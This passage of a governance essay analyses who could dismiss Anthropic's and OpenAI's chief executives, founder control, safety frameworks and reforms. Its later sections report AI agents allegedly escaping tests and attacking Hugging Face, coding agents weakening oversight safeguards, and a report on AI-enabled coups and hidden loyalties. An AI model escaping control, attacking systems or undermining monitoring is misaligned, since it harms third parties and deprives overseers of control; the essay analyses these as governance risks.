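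Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and those trustees or their successors have chosen every trustee since. Graham and colleagues found that a board's initial independence tends to last. If that also holds for trusts, the first selection matters a great deal. Mowshowitz objects that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument better than most trustees could, but none of the four made a career in AI research.

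### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The founders' 50.1% does not by itself let them dismiss him either, since Delaware law leaves the choice of officers to the board by default and the founders elect only three directors. A majority of directors would have to vote to dismiss him at a meeting.

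Four of the seven seats belong to the Trust, so its directors could outvote the other three if they voted together. In October 2026, however, they held only three seats, because the software executive Jay Kreps had resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the remaining Trust directors as Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the other three seats.

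If those six had split evenly over dismissing the chief executive, the motion would have failed. The charter in force before the listing let him break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest, but he would not have needed that power to keep his job. The Trust's directors seem to have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's appointment in April and Kreps's departure, which took away the majority that the Trust was supposed to have at Anthropic. Departures also changed the balance of OpenAI's board, where three of them gave Altman's critics a majority.

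The Trust can fill its vacancy, but it does not fully control all four of its seats. A Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust fills that seat, or removes the director in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust.

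The Trust can therefore count on choosing three directors, and the founders can count on another three if most of them agree. In a dispute over the chief executive, the employees might decide who fills the seventh seat. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could influence who sat on the board only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote and can use it without making that threat, so a popular chief executive would find it easier to mobilise them. But a secret ballot could also work against him. Some employees who signed the OpenAI letter may have feared their colleagues' reaction, and they could have voted as they liked in private.

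If four founders turned against Amodei, they could remove him from the board, but that would not end his employment as chief executive. They could then elect a director who would vote with the Trust's directors. A split among the founders is probably his greatest vulnerability, because it would not require a hostile investor and the founders would be well placed to reassure the staff. There is no public sign of such a split.

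### How the arrangement can change

Amending the charter normally requires the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholders' votes, which the founders have. But Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would damage its special rights, so the trustees could block an amendment that took away their seats. The earlier charter contained a similar protection. As loops notes, it required the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes to convert the Trust's stock to ordinary shares.

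The Trust's agreement is a possible weak point. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the threshold were 75% of the general votes, the founders, with 50.1%, would need about half of the remaining votes, while all the other shareholders together could not reach it without the founders. Such a provision would protect the Trust from investors far better than from founders.

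Much of the criticism before the listing was about the secrecy of these terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque. loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree. Both can be right, since the founders and employees are two of those parties and might well agree in a crisis over Amodei.

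Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL, once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of their directors each year. This would slow a hostile takeover, but it would also slow shareholders trying to replace a failing chief executive by electing new directors.

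### What a dismissal would put at risk

Anthropic's board would have more time than OpenAI's had, because the company is much richer and a new CEO would not have to raise money in the first month. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports net proceeds of $78.8 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The banks then bought extra shares worth about $12 billion. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimated the company already had, the total is nearly $250 billion.

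But Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Growing revenue, which reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, will have to cover much of the difference, and new investors may have to cover some of it. The listing has therefore made the company less dependent on Amodei to raise money in the short term, but it still depends on him.

Investors who dislike a dismissal can now sell their shares at once, and Nvidia's board faced that pressure in November 2026. Anthropic's directors are better protected than Nvidia's in one respect, because shareholders cannot vote them out. Vonk notes that, according to the prospectus, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

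Amazon and Google matter more to Anthropic as suppliers and partners than as shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If a dismissal led customers to leave, Anthropic could miss those targets and lose funding just when it needed it. Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have any right to approve a change of chief executive, and Microsoft had no such right at OpenAI in 2023.

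Dependence on key staff is the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic's employees can expect to sell their shares on the stock market rather than wait for a tender offer, but the CEO's dismissal could still make those shares worth much less. Google and Amazon have the computing power to take on a departing team, and Google builds competing models. If the team moved to either company, even directors who cared only about safety would have little to gain from letting Anthropic collapse.

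The Trust could probably use its legal power over Amodei only with the support of several of his co-founders. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman resigned after Altman was fired, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. If Anthropic's other founders left with Amodei, the staff would have several people to follow. If most of them stayed and one became chief executive, the staff would have a leader they already knew, which OpenAI's board failed to provide.

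### Whether founders should have this much control

Anthropic defends its arrangement by arguing that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as KSL quotes from the prospectus. According to Vonk, the founders' letter to investors says they may move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage, and will keep advertising out of Claude. Shareholders with the power to vote the directors out might use it over either choice.

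The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in general terms in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). By "idiosyncratic vision" they mean a founder's belief in a plan whose value he cannot prove to others. Suppose a project costs 100 and will return 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A founder who puts the chance of success at 60% expects 180, while investors who put it at 20% expect 60 and would cancel the project. If he is right, their power to stop him hurts them, because they would have received most of the profit.

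Goshen and Hamdani argue that control is valuable to a founder even if he never uses it to enrich himself, and that investors accept his control in exchange for a share of the results. They would let courts police transactions in which the founder takes more than his share, but they oppose legal rules that would force him to give up control whenever investors lost patience.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel replied in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the benefits of such control usually shrink with time while its costs grow. A founder who was the best leader when the company listed may be a poor one twenty years later, when the technology has changed or he has grown old. Their leading example was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, during a court dispute over his mental capacity. Founders also tend to sell shares while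 keeping their votes, so their own mistakes cost them less and less.

Anthropic's founders are an unusual example of this second problem. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. If the company lost $1 billion in value, the founders would together lose about $100 million today but only $20 million after the donations. They would hold 50.1% of the general vote in both cases.

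Founders with little money at stake have less reason to release an unsafe model to raise the share price, which supports the company's case. But they also have less to lose if they pursue a mistaken idea of what humanity needs. Bebchuk and Kastiel measured the costs of founder control mainly by outside investors' losses, so their argument does not show which danger is greater at an AI developer.

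Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns.

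Three years is also too short to test an argument that costs rise as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies for longer in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. They found that companies with unequal voting rights tended to be worth more than similar companies at first, but the advantage faded over the following years. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's prediction better than it fits a permanent benefit from founder control.

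Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that unequal voting rights expire after a fixed period unless outside shareholders chose to extend them. The Class F share has an end point but no fixed date, so it could last five years or thirty, as Vonk observes. Anthropic's founders are still easier to restrain than Musk or Zuckerberg, because they must agree among themselves and can elect only a minority of the board.

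Goshen and Hamdani's argument should be strongest where outsiders can't judge a founder's plan, as is often the case in AI research. For the same reason, directors will find it hard to tell whether the founder's vision is mistaken. If he is wrong about safety, many of the people harmed will never have bought shares or agreed to his control.

### What safety frameworks leave to executives

A board that defers to a founder on business could still keep specific safety decisions for itself. The natural place to do so is a safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median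 of 18%.

Decision-making was among the vaguest parts of the frameworks. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not specify who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues also looked for a senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and the median score on this criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

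The chief executive will usually make any decision that no document reserves for the board. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or his designee has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release, although the Foundation's safety committee can intervene. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final judgement on whether the company's safeguards were sufficient, and were to inform the board and the Trust. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Yet Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

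Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may be stricter or weaker than actual practice, and borrowed their standards from industries that have had decades to develop them. Low scores therefore do not prove that these companies behave carelessly. Some vagueness is also reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But a framework combining the best existing practices would have scored 54%, so the developers could have committed to much more without inventing anything new. Some had instead weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

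Vague commitments also make it harder to dismiss a chief executive. If a framework allows a release whenever the risk seems "acceptable", directors who object can cite only their own judgement against the chief executive's. If it specifies a test result that must stop a release, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, they can show staff and investors a breach. OpenAI's directors had no evidence that clear when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

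The law adds only a little pressure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that amount in about eight minutes.

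## Which changes would let a board use its legal power

Most proposed reforms try to remove whatever makes dismissing a chief executive ruinous for the board, because fines that a company can earn back in minutes do little to restrain its chief executive. These changes could help at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose directors have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but might not dare to use it. At SpaceX or Meta, where the founder has enough votes to decide the matter, they would hardly help. No AI developer is known to have relied on any of these changes in a dispute over its chief executive, so the evidence comes mainly from earlier removals and from theory.

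### A successor who will defend the decision

A company with a prepared successor depends less on its chief executive to raise money and keep staff. In the first example of the dismissal rule, the board could accept up to a 29% chance of a mass departure. If preparation raised the value of a successful handover from 80 to 90, that limit would rise to nearly 38%.

Market Basket's shops stayed open in 2025 under managers the staff already knew. But Nvidia took Huang back even though it had an experienced replacement, and Uber kept operating for two months without a replacement CEO. A good deputy can reassure employees and customers, but has less effect on investors or politicians who want a particular person in charge.

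The successor also has to support the dismissal in public, which Murati did not do. Directors of any company can ask, without raising suspicion, for a plan in case the chief executive falls ill. Such a plan only partly solves the problem, because an executive who would stand in for a sick founder may refuse to replace a dismissed one, and might tell the founder if directors asked. Directors can learn more by letting a deputy run the company and deal with the main investors alone while the founder is on leave.

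A founder can defeat a succession plan by deciding which executives gain experience and by pushing out anyone who looks like a rival. The board would therefore need a say in hiring and dismissing the most senior executives.

### Staff and advisers who answer to the board

Direct access to employees reduces the board's dependence on the chief executive for information. OpenAI's undertakings already provide for some of this access. The Delaware Department of Justice lists access to the company's employees, research and models among the nonprofit's rights.

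Employees will use such a channel only if doing so is safe. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They propose that an outside supervisor keep the names of employees who challenge a decision, and that these employees' pay and promotion not depend on the decision going ahead.

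Outside advisers can make up for directors' inexperience. A LegalTech News article points out that even a seasoned director may have lived through only a few dozen crises or major transactions in a career, while specialist advisers handle dozens a year. Delaware courts also look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers. The article is by lawyers who sell such advice, but OpenAI's board illustrates the point, since an experienced investigator would probably have asked Sutskever whom he had interviewed.

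OpenAI's directors could not question more people without alerting Altman. A board could avoid this problem by having its own lawyer interview a range of employees every year, so that an interview would not reveal an inquiry. The lawyer must answer to the directors, because a lawyer hired and paid by management has a reason to protect management.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Directors would benefit if the evaluators could report to them without going through the chief executive.

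Better information makes a board more likely to dismiss the right person for good reasons, but does much less to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors had the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer as sources, and still had to reinstate the CEO they had dismissed.

### Funding and computing contracts

LegalTech News notes that Altman played a key part in raising $13 billion for OpenAI and in securing computing power from Microsoft. If contracts for funding and computing power stay in force regardless of who is CEO, a successor doesn't have to secure them again in the first week.

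Investment fund contracts often contain "key person" clauses, which let investors stop committing money if a named manager leaves. A board that wants to remain free to replace the CEO should refuse such clauses, or at least know which contracts contain them. Investors can tie their money to other conditions. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not reorganised by the end of the year. A contract could also guarantee funding as long as the company keeps its mission and meets its financial targets.

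Investors betting on a founder would charge for such a guarantee, perhaps by paying less for their shares. It would also cover only existing commitments, so the board of a company that needs another funding round next year would still worry about who can raise it.

Contracts of this kind would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff, rather than a loss of computing power, hurt the directors. A clause forbidding a supplier to make such an offer would address that threat, but it would restrict employees' freedom and might be illegal. In 2010, Apple, Google and several other companies settled a US Justice Department case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. Even a lawful clause would bind only the companies that signed it, so a rival with spare computers could make the same offer.

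### The timing of share sales

In the resignation game, when a dismissal put a tender offer in doubt, employees had to be 80% sure that their colleagues would stay, up from 50%. A board could remove this effect by delaying the dismissal until the buyers have paid, or by requiring the buyers to complete the purchase regardless of who is chief executive.

Buyers would want a discount for that second option. If they saw a 5% chance of a dismissal before the sale closed, and expected it to cut the shares' value by 40%, they would offer about 2% less. That discount seems small, but both the 5% and the 40% are guesses.

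It also matters who arranges the sale. LegalTech News credits Altman's connections in Silicon Valley with making OpenAI's 2023 offer possible, so employees could reasonably see him as the source of the money. Regular sales that the board approves would weaken that association.

The change could also backfire. Employees who have just sold their shares have less to lose by resigning. If the company holds two share sales a year and each takes two months, directors who wait for every sale to close cannot act for a third of the year, even for serious misconduct.

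### A plan for explaining the dismissal

Directors need to win over employees and investors before those groups conclude that the company is collapsing. OpenAI's board had no clear communication plan, according to LegalTech News, and Altman's side shaped the story on social media. With a plan, directors would decide in advance what evidence they can publish, who will speak to the staff, which suppliers to call, and what will happen to pay and to share sales.

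The best evidence that preparation helps is Market Basket in 2025, where the board promised to keep the bonuses and spent months on the removal, but many other things had also changed there since 2014. Explaining the decision doesn't always persuade people either. Murati and Sutskever knew the board's reasons and still signed the letter against it.

A board could also announce in advance that anyone who gives it a false account of a safety review will be suspended during an independent inquiry. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move past a preset limit, so that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, nobody has to decide on a halt during a panic. Staff would know the board's rule before it applied to anyone they admired, and the chief executive would get the hearing that Altman was denied.

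A suspension, like any removal that can be reversed, gives the chief executive's supporters a reason to campaign for reinstatement. A fixed date for the inquiry's findings would shorten the campaign but not prevent it. A chief executive who knows the rule may also learn to mislead directors by omission, which is harder to prove than a false statement.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call an authority to stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Boards could rehearse a dismissal as companies rehearse their responses to cyberattacks, by asking advisers to play angry investors, a rival employer and a reluctant successor. A rehearsal could reveal that nobody has the main supplier's telephone number or a statement ready for the staff, though it would not show how real employees would behave.

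### Toner and McCauley's case for outside enforcement

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, concluded that stronger boards would not be enough. In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They had joined the board hoping its unusual structure would work, and thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, OpenAI should have been able to. They asked governments to regulate, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones from competition. In a talk that year, Toner called for a system of reporting incidents and for outside auditors so that AI companies "aren't just grading their own homework," as OODA Loop reported.

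One company's failure cannot prove that self-governance always fails, and the two former directors had a motive to blame the structure rather than their own handling of it. Taylor and Summers, their successors, replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale's review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made replacing Altman necessary. The essay's main argument does not depend on who was right about him. The legal affairs site Lawfare explains that OpenAI created its for-profit business because a pure nonprofit could not pay for enough data and computing power. Investors, and employees whose pay depended on their money, then had a reason to resist any board that put that money at risk.

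LegalTech News draws nearly the opposite lesson. Its lawyers blame a six-person board that had little governance experience and no investor representatives. Start-up boards usually combine founders, large investors and one or two independent directors, which roughly matches control to financial interest. A board like that might have foreseen the revolt, warned Microsoft and prepared a successor. Evidence that investors often improve start-ups by replacing founders supports this view.

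But OpenAI's investors wanted Altman to stay. If they had held board seats, they would probably have prevented his dismissal rather than made it last. Shareholder discipline makes removals easier to enforce partly by limiting them to chief executives the shareholders no longer want. That is reasonable for a company that exists to make money, but it does not protect people outside the company whom a profitable product might harm. Adding experienced directors is easier to defend than giving investors control, because a retired regulator or former chief executive can know how to manage a crisis without owning shares.

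### What an attorney general can enforce

Outside enforcers such as state attorneys general do not need the chief executive's goodwill and cannot lose their staff to Microsoft. OpenAI's agreements require senior executives to be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and a committee of the nonprofit's board to be available twice a year, according to Not For Private Gain. When OpenAI gives notice of a transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, the attorneys general can hire experts to examine it at OpenAI's expense.

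On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over AI agents that escaped from tests. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations. If they are true, California is having the same difficulty getting information as OpenAI's directors had in 2023, even though the state can demand documents and signed an agreement a year before the suit that promised it regular access.

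Financial penalties are also a weak deterrent here. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, but the court could count many more, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. An injunction requiring safeguards would matter more, because OpenAI would have to obey it even if its chief executive disagreed.

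A lawsuit or court order can give directors a reason to act that investors and staff will understand. Directors can defend a decision that a court requires more easily than one based on a loss of trust that nobody is allowed to describe. None of this lets an attorney general appoint a chief executive, and few boards would want that.

However, public officials face elections, may lack technical staff, and may not want to damage a large local employer. Official pressure can also protect a chief executive, as when Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang after the federal government spoke up for him.

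### How a public listing changes the balance

A public listing weakens a chief executive's hold over the board in two ways. The company can raise money from thousands of investors instead of a few who know the founder personally, and its employees can sell shares without waiting for a tender offer.

In exchange, directors of a listed company face an immediate public reaction in the share price. Nvidia's fall and recovery showed that these movements can be large and hard to interpret. If the price stays low, the company raises less money from new shares, and employees' share-based pay loses value, which gives them a reason to leave. American rules also forbid a listed company to give selected investors important news before the public unless they agree to keep it confidential. A board would need that agreement before consulting its main shareholders about such news, and some might refuse because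 they generally could not trade the shares until the news was public.

A public listing might affect whether OpenAI's directors keep their seats. Not For Private Gain reports that the Foundation can remove the company's directors and that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove them, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, the required share would fall to about 83%. Such majorities are rare, so a falling share price is a greater threat to directors than a removal vote.

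The Foundation has another reason to watch the stock price because it will receive additional shares if the value of the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the Foundation's directors to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

A sell-off of Anthropic's shares would not threaten its directors' seats, and any estimate of how much it would influence them is a forecast. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks, and OpenAI had not listed.

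### Automated research and the threat to leave

The staff's threat to leave works because the company cannot do its research without them. AI agents could change that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's research agents handle. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

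These are OpenAI's estimates of past results, and they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The company cautioned that the choice of tasks may have changed since March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A 46% success rate does not mean that agents replace 46% of the staff, because people still have to choose the tasks and find the failures.

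The median researcher said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that agents already do work that many colleagues would otherwise do. It doesn't show that OpenAI could survive losing 97% of its staff, the prospect its board faced in 2023.

The dismissal rule shows what further progress could do. Keep *K* at 60 and *S* at 80, and suppose that agents can make up a share *a* of the loss from a mass departure. *D* then rises from 10 to 10 + 70*a*:

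| Share of the loss that agents make up (*a*) | *D* | Dismiss if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 29% |
| 25% | 27.5 | 38% |
| 50% | 45 | 57% |
| 75% | 62.5 | No limit |

With *a* at 75%, a board would rather lose all its staff and rely on agents than keep a chief executive it wants to dismiss, so a staff revolt could no longer stop the dismissal. Nobody has measured *a* at any company. OpenAI reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern still works under human direction. Outsiders may also struggle to follow the progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

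Automation could also make departures more dangerous. If twenty people with enough computing power can do what once took several hundred, a founder only needs to take twenty people to a rival. Bargaining power would shift from the staff as a whole to a few researchers and whoever supplies the computers.

The same change could free a chief executive from dependence on staff. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven after thousands of employees protested and some resigned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that this kind of check could disappear. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a small group or even one person could manage without those people.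 The report is mainly about seizing control of a state, but it counts the leaders of AI companies among those who could attempt it. They might have sole access to the most capable systems, or make the systems loyal to them in ways others could not detect.

This is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. For a company, it implies that automation helps whoever controls the AI agents when the board dismisses the chief executive. If the interim chief executive can direct the agents and the dismissed one cannot, the board can outlast a walkout. But the founder may still run the company after being dismissed if the founder's allies hold the passwords and allocate the computing power.

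Automation could also deprive directors of their best sources of information. Sutskever and Murati went to the board because what they had seen troubled them, and an agent will do the same only if someone has designed it to. Agents can also weaken supervision directly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

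*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that developers set rules for who may use their most advanced systems internally, with one body to oversee those decisions and another to monitor daily use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties and to give several parties access to powerful capabilities. To be useful to a board, these proposals would need to send records of what AI agents do to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. If the monitoring team answered to the chief executive, the directors would still depend on one person's account.
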